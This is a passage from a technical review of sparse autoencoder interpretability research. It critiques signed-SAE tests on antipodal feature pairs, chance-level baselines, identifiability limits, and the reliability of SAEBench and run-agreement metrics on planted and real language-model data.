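Signed recoverability is a graded version of the same score. For each pair, the researchers compute the correlation between c and the best of the well-aligned latents over the samples in which the pair is active, then average over pairs.

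### The antipodal-pair test

Wieciech and colleagues use both scores in a test called Protocol C, which follows the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. They place k antipodal pairs on a circle, so the activation vectors have only two dimensions. They train a signed SAE with k latents and an ordinary SAE with 2k latents.

When each sample contained only one feature from one pair, both SAEs learned roughly the expected directions for k = 8, with one per feature in the ordinary SAE and one per axis in the signed SAE. A histogram of one signed latent's values had a large spike at zero and a cluster on each side, as it should if the latent represents both features of a pair.

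The researchers then used 16 pairs and increased the number active in each sample, with 16 random seeds per setting. With two or more pairs active, the consolidation rate of the 16-latent signed SAE fell below 0.05, while signed recoverability stayed at about 0.55. A signed SAE with 32 latents lost recoverability faster. The paper attributes this to the SAE having a choice between one-latent and two-latent solutions. Wieciech and colleagues limit their claim about single-latent consolidation to samples with one active pair.

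A consolidation rate below 0.05 can occur alongside a correlation of 0.55 because the rate counts each latent either fully or not at all. Suppose the true coefficients are always +1 or −1, equally often, and a latent also outputs +1 or −1. If the latent has the right sign 77.5% of the time for both positive and negative coefficients, the correlation is 0.775 − 0.225 = 0.55. Under a strict sign rule, a dictionary made up only of such latents would have a consolidation rate of zero.

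However, the paper doesn't make clear which pairs the 0.55 average includes. It chooses the best latent for each pair "using the same sign-consistency checks" as the consolidation rate. If pairs with no passing latent counted as zero, the average could not be higher than that rate. So either the checks only help to rank the candidates, or the average leaves out the pairs that fail. In the second case, 0.55 would describe at most 12 of the 256 pairs in the 16 runs.

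### When both features of a pair are present

In a separate sweep, the researchers kept one pair active per sample but let its two features occur together. They used eight pairs and raised the correlation between the two features from −1, where they never occur together, to 0, where they are independent. The consolidation rate declined gradually as the correlation rose, whereas it dropped suddenly in the other sweep.

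Some decline is unavoidable, because features in opposite directions cancel. If one has a size of 3 and the other a size of 1, the activation vector is the same as if the first were present alone with a size of 2. No SAE could tell these two cases apart, whether or not its latents are signed. The true coefficient is also poorly defined when both features are active, since the paper makes it positive when one is active and negative when the other is.

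Cancellation could be common when the two features in a pair are close to independent. If each feature is present in half of the samples in which its pair is selected, and their correlation is ρ, both are present in (1 + ρ)/4 of those samples. This fraction is zero at ρ = −1, one in eight at ρ = −0.5 and one in four at ρ = 0.

### What random directions would score

The paper gives no chance level for these scores, but it is easy to calculate for two dimensions. An absolute cosine of at least 0.9 means that a latent lies within 25.8 degrees of the axis. A random direction in the plane does so with a probability of 4 × 25.8 / 360, or 0.29. The chance that at least one of eight random latents passes is

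1 − (1 − 0.287)⁸ = 0.93

With 16 latents, it is more than 0.99.

When only one pair is active, the other two conditions add almost nothing. The activation vector is cu, so a signed latent that projects each sample onto the latent's direction d has the value c(u · d). Once its orientation is corrected, this value is perfectly correlated with c and always has the right sign. Eight random latents of this kind would have an average consolidation rate of 0.93. A high rate with one active pair is therefore almost no evidence that an SAE has learned the planted axes, and the plot of the learned directions is better evidence.

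One latent can also count for several pairs, because the definition doesn't require a different latent for each. If the eight axes are evenly spaced, neighboring ones are 22.5 degrees apart, so a latent exactly on one axis also counts for the axes on either side. Three well-placed latents are enough for a perfect rate of 1.0, even if the other five are dead. With 16 evenly spaced axes, four latents are enough. Reporting the number of different latents that meet the conditions would show when this happens.

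Any direction in the plane lies within 25.8 degrees of at least four of the 16 evenly spaced axes, so even an SAE with a single working latent would meet the alignment condition for at least a quarter of the pairs. The drop to a rate below 0.05 with two active pairs must therefore come mostly from failures of the correlation and sign conditions.

The signed recoverability of 0.55 also doesn't show that the trained latents have found the planted axes, because a random latent could score higher. Suppose two pairs are active, with independent signs and similar sizes. A random latent that passes the alignment rule, and whose value is again just how far the sample extends along its direction, would have a correlation of about 0.8 with the true coefficient. The trained latents probably score lower because the sparsity penalty sets them to zero on many samples.

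### Why two dimensions are too few

Any two different axes span the plane, so almost any activation vector can be written as a combination of any two of them. With 16 axes, there are 120 ways to choose two. If a sample contains two active pairs, you can't tell which two they are from that sample alone.

The sparsity penalty can even be lower for the wrong answer. Suppose there are 16 evenly spaced axes, and the pairs at 0 and 45 degrees are both active with a coefficient of 1. Their sum is (1.71, 0.71), which lies exactly on a third axis, at 22.5 degrees. An SAE that had learned all 16 directions perfectly could reproduce this vector with one latent at 1.85. The correct answer needs two latents whose values sum to 2, so its L0 and L1 penalty are both higher.

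The sign of the pair at 0 degrees is ambiguous even when the pair is known to be active, because the same vector also equals −1.85 along that axis plus 3.62 along the axis at 11.25 degrees. A method could choose the decomposition with smaller coefficients, but it would sometimes be wrong. If the consolidation rate requires every sign to be right, no method can do well, so part of the collapse comes from the test itself.

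Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, study features that need several dimensions each. They show that once an SAE can activate as many latents as a subspace has dimensions, any set of perpendicular directions that spans the subspace reconstructs it exactly. In Protocol C, two perpendicular latents could reproduce every sample without lying on any planted axis. Dalili and Mahdavi also show that an L1 penalty can favor adding more directions to a set that already reconstructs everything.

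If the directions are in general position and the space has at least 2n dimensions, a sample with n active axes has only one explanation with n axes. With fewer dimensions, some combination of 2n directions adds up to zero, and adding it to one explanation can produce another. One active pair is therefore identifiable in two dimensions, but two active pairs need at least four. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that when explanations are unique in this way, a large enough set of samples can also determine the directions, up to order and scale. By its formula, a suitable set of 28,800 samples would be enough for 16 axes with two active at a time.

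It may still be possible to find the planted axes from the full distribution when single samples are ambiguous, because samples in which one active pair is much stronger than the other lie close to the stronger pair's axis. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) gives conditions under which the full distribution determines the directions of independent sources, even when there are more sources than measurements. But a method that had learned every axis would still have to guess which ones were active in a particular sample.

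The collapse is therefore weak evidence about signed SAEs in larger spaces. In the paper's calibration test, an average of 6.4 axes were active in 512 dimensions, and single signed latents still gave nearly correct sizes on both sides. That test had only 128 axes, so it involved no superposition, while Protocol C puts 16 axes in two dimensions. A sweep between these two settings would be more informative. With 16 axes in eight dimensions, for example, samples with up to four active pairs would have a unique explanation, and 16 random latents would include one aligned with a given axis only about 1.5% of the time.

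### Counting axes or features

A signed SAE can also score poorly even when it works correctly. Suppose the answer key lists the 2k features of k antipodal pairs separately, and the SAE has one perfect latent for each pair. One-to-one matching assigns each latent only one feature, so k features go unmatched and recall can't exceed 0.5. Wieciech and colleagues avoid this in their calibration test by matching latents to axes.

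Matching to axes creates the opposite problem, because it can give full credit to an SAE that covers only one side of each. These are the scores that three idealized SAEs would get on eight pairs, with one feature present at a time:

| Score | 8 signed latents | 8 non-negative latents, one per axis | 16 non-negative latents, two per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features detected | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
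| One-to-one recall over 16 features | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One-to-one recall over 8 axes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cosine-based MCC, sign ignored | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pair consolidation rate | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two SAEs have identical decoder directions, so no score based only on those directions can distinguish them. The consolidation rate does distinguish them, but it is zero for both an SAE that misses half of the features and one that detects them all. A fair comparison needs both the number of features detected with the right sign and the number of latents used.

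### The cost of packing unrelated features together

A signed latent can also combine two features that are not opposites. Let u and v be the directions of two features that are equally common, equally large and never present together, and let c now be the cosine between them, with c no greater than zero. If one latent has to represent both, its best direction is halfway between u and −v. The share of their squared length that it fails to reconstruct is then

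(1 + c) / 2

For exact opposites, the cosine c between the two feature directions is −1 and the loss is zero. At c = −0.5, the directions are 120 degrees apart and the loss is a quarter. When the directions are at right angles, the loss is half, which is no better than representing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other.

One latent therefore represents a pair best when the features point in nearly opposite directions, but an SAE with too few latents may still pair features that are less closely opposed. The alignment threshold would not exclude all such pairs. A latent halfway between u and −v has a cosine of at least 0.9 with both whenever c is −0.62 or lower. At c = −0.62, the two features are only 128 degrees apart, and the latent loses 19% of each feature's squared length.

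Planted data show whether two features point in opposite directions, but people interpreting a language model usually care about opposite meanings. Features with opposite directions can have unrelated meanings, because training pairs features by how well they reconstruct the data.

### A blinded audit of two-sided latents

Wieciech and colleagues tested whether the two sides of a latent had opposite meanings in signed SAEs trained on two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. They took 150 latents that were active on both sides, 25 from each of three places in each model. For each side of a latent, they collected 12 passages in which it was active, eight from among the strongest examples and four chosen at random. They hid the sizes of the activations and which side was positive.

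Two language models each described the two sides of a latent, then judged whether the sides were opposites, related in some other way, unrelated or impossible to classify. Both models found clear opposition in only two of 135 latents (1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 4.7%). One of these latents separated concrete, countable plural nouns from abstract ones.

Most latents had two unrelated sides, and the same was true of the comparison groups:

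| Items judged | Unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two-sided latents in the signed gated SAEs | 64% |
| Two-sided latents in AbsTopK SAEs | 59% |
| Nearly opposite latents in ordinary gated SAEs | 63% |
| Sides of different latents, paired at random | 65% |

Zhu and colleagues illustrate their AbsTopK SAE with a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". The audit suggests that such latents are uncommon, at least in the SAEs that Wieciech and colleagues trained.

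However, the judges were not very reliable. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the researchers split the passages from one side of a latent into two sets, the judges recognized them as related only 75% of the time, so 64% may overstate how many latents have unrelated sides. Both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of the latents, and an opposition that neither judge could name would not count. The low rate of nameable opposites is still convincing, because both judges correctly labeled all four test items with known opposites.

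The two sides can nevertheless have opposite effects on the model. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers pushed 146 of these latents to strongly positive and negative values and compared how each push changed the next-token probabilities. Their score is 1 if the two pushes have exactly opposite effects and −1 if they have the same effect. The signed latents averaged 0.83. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing either way disturbed the model in similar ways.

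Nearly opposite latents from ordinary gated SAEs scored between −0.38 and −0.71. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that such a pair doesn't act as one axis, but a signed latent does. However, two exactly opposite decoder directions would allow the same pushes as one signed latent, so these pairs probably weren't close enough to opposite for a fair comparison. AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99, even though most of them had unrelated sides.

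## Do the scores used on real models track recovery of planted features?

Wieciech and colleagues needed language models as judges because a real model comes with no list of planted features. Anyone who trains an SAE on a real model has the same problem, so researchers usually measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations, how well its latents predict known properties of the text, how well a short description predicts when a latent fires, and how closely separate training runs agree. They can compute most of these scores on planted data too, and check whether a high score goes with good recovery.

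### Reconstruction error

SAEs that reconstruct the same data equally well can recover very different numbers of planted features. In the unequal-frequency test of Korznikov and colleagues, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

TopK's lead was even larger with equal frequencies. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the lead to TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents in every sample. The other types only have to meet a limit on average, which leaves training more ways to fit the data. Training details could also explain part of the lead, since Vafaii and colleagues greatly improved a JumpReLU SAE by changing them.

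Reconstruction does better as a ranking. Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four types on SynthSAEBench:

| SAE | L0 setting | Variance explained | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100 | 95% | 0.83 |
| TopK | 20 | 90% | 0.64 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 89% | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 89% | 0.50 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 84% | 0.44 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 84% | 0.38 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 80% | 0.32 |
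| Matryoshka | 20 | 77% | 0.31 |

The paper presents these results as further evidence that reconstruction can be good when recovery is poor, and the BatchTopK SAE with 80% and 0.32 is a clear case. But the SAEs rank in almost the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The two rankings don't always agree. In the benchmark's original tests, Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction and the worst F1.

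### When L0 is wrong

An SAE with the wrong directions can even score better on reconstruction than one with the right directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that this happens when the SAE's L0 is lower than the average number of features present in a sample.

For example, suppose features u and v are at right angles, both have size 1, and u is present in 40% of samples. The SAE has too few active latents to represent u separately, so its offset b supplies the average amount, 0.4u. If u is present in 60% of the samples that contain v, the average in those samples is 0.6u. Adding 0.2u to v's latent makes up the difference and reduces the squared error on those samples from 0.28 to 0.24. If u is present in only 20% of the samples with v, the best addition is −0.2u. The latent for v therefore picks up a positive part of any missing feature that is more common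 than usual when v is present, and a negative part of any that is less common.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found both effects with five features in 20 dimensions and an average of two features present per sample. The first feature was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then initialized another SAE at the correct directions and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features moved away from their correct directions and picked up part of the first feature's direction, with the same sign as the correlation.

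A larger experiment used 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present per sample. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, yet the SAE's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions and the same L0. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the correct SAE would look much worse. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, the correct directions are not a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from them.

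An L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents, but many other latents were still correct. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training ended with the correct features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. The SynthSAEBench results above fit this pattern. Its samples contain 34 features on average, so an L0 of 20 is too low and 100 is too high, and all four types of SAE did better at 100.

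The correct L0 is unknown for real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest averaging the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of latents. Mixed latents share components, which raises this average. In the toy data, the average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for the small language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing scores peaked at roughly the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

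This is reasonable evidence that many SAEs are too sparse, but it comes from comparing one substitute for an answer key with another. In Gemma, the average cosine was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it is better for ruling out very low values of L0 than for finding the best one. The right L0 is not enough either, because three of the four types of SAE failed on the toy data of Korznikov and colleagues even with L0 set exactly right.

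### SAEs with random parts

Three other scores are common for SAEs trained on language models:

- Sparse probing picks the few latents whose activity differs most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment. It then trains a classifier on those latents alone and measures its accuracy.
- Automated explanation asks one language model to describe a latent from the passages that activate it most. A second model uses the description to predict which other passages activate the latent.
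- RAVEL, a test of causal editing, swaps latent values between two words. A good edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still have it answer that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone.

Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores by fixing parts of an SAE at random values. A high score for such an SAE can't come from whatever the fixed part would normally have learned. They used three versions:

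- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160 and averaged over three seeds:

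| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated explanation, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7.

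The paper's abstract overstates the result by saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. The claim relies on the best baseline for each score, which are the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for causal editing. No single baseline came close to the trained SAEs on every score. Across three model layers and two types of SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on probing with one latent in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30.

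The gaps are still small given how much these SAEs are missing. Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.50, so with one latent the frozen decoder kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. One reason the researchers give for the high probing scores is that, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any property.

The soft-frozen SAE can still learn a good deal about each feature's direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction. But the 0.8 limit lets a latent move 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting direction, whereas the best of 73,728 random latents would have a cosine of only about 0.09. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a cosine of about 0.31. Causal editing then fell only slightly,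 from 0.73 to 0.68, so the score does seem to need just rough alignment.

Some of the other near-matches in causal editing carry little information because the trained SAEs hardly edited anything. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored 0.51–0.53 and the baselines 0.48–0.52. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at changing the target and succeed completely at leaving other facts alone.

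Korznikov and colleagues also found that frozen TopK SAEs were competitive with trained ones on Gemma, and concluded that TopK's success on planted data is an artifact of the simple setup. They may be right, but this test can't show that. If the scores barely change when directions are random, they can't show whether TopK recovers more of the real model's features than other SAEs do.

### Checking benchmark scores on planted data

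*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* checks the scores in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for language-model SAEs. Besides the three above, SAEBench includes two scores that switch latents off:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example texts in which every doctor is a man, so that the classifier can rely on gender. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
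- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several professions. It switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier, then checks whether that classifier loses more accuracy than the others.

One test took a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B and damaged it. In one copy, the researcher shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so every latent fired as before but added the wrong direction. Another copy had random weights and about the same L0:

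| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, standard version | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, larger version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated explanation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and automated explanation use only the latents' values, so their scores don't change when every decoder direction is wrong. The frozen decoder's high probing accuracy therefore shows that an encoder can learn useful firing patterns around random directions, but not that the firing patterns are random too.

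The other three scores detect the shuffle, but detecting gross damage is easier than ranking working SAEs. To test ranking, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. It replaces questions such as "is this person a doctor?" with "is planted feature 1,347 present?" or combinations such as "is either of these two features present?". It then computes the rank correlation between each benchmark score and two measures of true quality, MCC for directions and F1 for firings. RAVEL and automated explanation need real text, so they are missing from this test.

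| Benchmark score | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing, combinations | 16 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

(The single features and the TPP features are among the 4,096 most common, which an SAE of this size could be expected to learn. The combinations each include some rarer features as well.)

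Probing scores track MCC fairly well, even though probing never uses the decoder and MCC uses only the decoder. The paper's explanation is that both tolerate false alarms. A probe learns its own threshold, so it can ignore a latent's weak, mistaken firings, whereas F1 counts all of them.

Probing accuracy saturates easily, though. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing for combinations of features is harder and separates the SAEs better.

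TPP at its standard setting of ten latents has no relationship with MCC and a negative one with F1. SCR at ten latents looks acceptable among the trained SAEs, but 11 of the 35 scored higher than the ideal SAE, whose directions and firings are perfect. At 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score worse on SCR. A likely reason is that a good SAE keeps the unwanted feature in one latent or a few, so switching off hundreds also removes features the classifier needs.

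The correlations are less precise than they would be with 35 independent designs, because the 35 SAEs are five types at seven values of L0. The paper also repeats the test on three variants of the planted data, where SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. It treats this range as proof that SCR is fragile, but chance could explain much of it. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation across five has a standard error of about 0.5 when there is no true relationship.

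Results from real models give independent support for rejecting TPP and SCR. The researcher trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as training went on, so an SAE that had learned almost nothing would have scored better than the finished one. Even with ten latents switched off, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs.

Even the better scores are less reliable when SAEs differ only slightly. In another test, the researcher trained four slight variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The others were RAVEL and two versions of the larger probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. On several other scores, including standard probing with one latent, a different variant scored best with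 each seed. A published improvement of 0.01 or 0.02 on one of these benchmarks from a single training run is therefore weak evidence that an SAE recovers more features.

### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE finds real features, training it again from a different random start should produce the same ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) measures this by computing the cosine-based MCC between two trained SAEs instead of between an SAE and the planted features.

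Song and colleagues apply the earlier theorem about when sparse data determine the planted directions to TopK SAEs. If two of these SAEs reconstruct a rich enough dataset perfectly, and each encoder returns the right latents for every sparse combination, they must have the same directions. With 16 features and three active at a time, the theorem's formula requires 940,800 suitable samples, while their toy experiment used 50,000. They therefore treat agreement between SAEs on real models as empirical evidence, not a guarantee.

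In that experiment, agreement and true recovery rose together as the TopK SAE trained. They also stayed close for the standard SAE, but this is weaker evidence that agreement tracks recovery, because that SAE's final recovery was close to chance and two sets of random latents would agree with each other about equally well.

The two measures come apart when the SAE is the wrong size:

| Planted features | Latents | Recovery | Agreement |
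|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 800, in 100 groups | 80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

With twice as many latents as features, an SAE learns several good versions of each feature. Different runs learn different versions, so low agreement between runs doesn't mean poor recovery. With too few latents, both scores are lower, and they are closer to chance than they look because the data in the last two rows have only 20 dimensions. By the calculation used earlier for random directions, 80 random latents would score about 0.67 on recovery and roughly 0.54 on agreement.

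In the last row, features from the same group appear together; the row above is otherwise the same. Grouping raised agreement from 0.62 to 0.67 and left recovery almost unchanged.

The most serious problem is that all runs can end up with the same error. In the earlier example of absorption, the SAE learns the parent's direction u correctly but gives the child's latent the direction of u + v. If every run learns these directions, any two runs agree perfectly, with a score of 1. But each run's recovery is (1 + 0.71) / 2, or 0.85, and each misses a fifth of the parent's occurrences. Song and colleagues describe agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery, which held in their experiments but does not hold in this example.

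A low L0 should have the same effect. The error calculation in *Sparse but Wrong* doesn't depend on the random start, so training favors mixing the same correlated features in every run. Song and colleagues also warn that too low an L0 can produce features that are consistent but incomplete, and they advise checking reconstruction alongside agreement. Checking reconstruction would catch an SAE that reconstructs badly, but not one that has absorbed a feature and still reconstructs perfectly.

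Agreement also doesn't depend on sign, so a latent along u in one run counts as a perfect match for a latent along −u in the other.

Agreement is more useful for exposing results that depend on the seed. In the Gemma experiment, two frozen decoders with different random directions would have an agreement of about 0.09, although both would score well on probing. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, Song and colleagues found an agreement of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, far above chance. The average cosine between matched latents was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common, so a high overall average can hide poor agreement on the rare ones.

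Latents that matched closely also received similar descriptions from a language model. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10 for similarity, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7, so the matched latents fire on similar text. But latents from two runs that had learned the same mixture of features would also receive similar descriptions.

### From toy data to real models

Whether any of this applies to real models depends on how closely they resemble the planted data. The main argument for a resemblance is that SAEs show some of the same patterns in both. Classifiers trained directly on activations outperform SAE latents on both SynthSAEBench and language models. SAEs recover rare features less well than common ones in planted data, and rare latents are less stable on Pythia. Probing accuracy on Gemma and Llama peaks at an intermediate L0, as recovery does in toy experiments.

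These parallels make the toy experiments more believable but don't establish a common cause. Rare latents, for example, could be unstable because the SAE was trained on too few examples of a real feature, or because no single feature existed.

In the equal-frequency toy data of Korznikov and colleagues, TopK recovered nearly all the planted features and BatchTopK almost none, yet on Pythia these two types had the highest agreement of the seven that Song and colleagues tested. Either the toy difference doesn't carry over to Pythia, or agreement doesn't reflect it. The training set-ups also differed, and Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each type its highest agreement.

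A failure on planted data is easier to interpret than a pass. SCR rated a perfect SAE below eleven imperfect ones on data built to suit SAEs, so there is little reason to trust it where the assumptions behind SAEs may not hold. Probing passed, but only on data in which every feature is a fixed direction and each sample is a sum of a few features. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, cite evidence that language models represent some concepts as circles or spirals. An SAE could score well at probing for the days of the week, for example, by covering parts of such a circle with separate latents, but it would be unclear what recovering a single direction meant.

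If activations are sums of features, adding a feature should add latents without removing any. Bolik and colleagues tested this prediction on both kinds of data. For the artificial data, they generated activations from 70 known directions and compared the latents active when two features were present with those active when each was present alone. Wide enough SAEs came close to the predicted result.

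They then gave language models phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel", and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the latents active for the noun alone, and longer phrases switched off more. The pattern was similar across models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, didn't behave differently enough to suggest that absorption was the main cause.

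The toy result clearly doesn't carry over to language models, but that doesn't settle whether the SAEs are at fault. In the artificial data, adding one feature leaves the other intact by construction. A language model may itself represent a shovel differently when the shovel is described as yellow. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model could have already used that information and stopped representing it.

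Some researchers approximate ground truth in real models by choosing tasks where they know what matters. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites two examples. Karvonen and colleagues used the positions of pieces in chess and Othello as known features for models trained on those games. Makelov, Lange and Nanda used labels to determine the directions in a supervised dictionary for a task where a language model has to identify the indirect object of a sentence. In both cases the activations come from a trained network rather than a generating equation, but the experimenter knows only what is true of the input. If an SAE has no latent for "there is a knight on F3", the SAE may have missed that feature, or the network may store the board in some other form.

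One could also add a few planted directions to a real model's activations and train an SAE on the result. The SAE would have to find them despite real interference from whatever else the model represents, and their directions and true coefficients would be known exactly. However, the planted features would still be linear and sparse.
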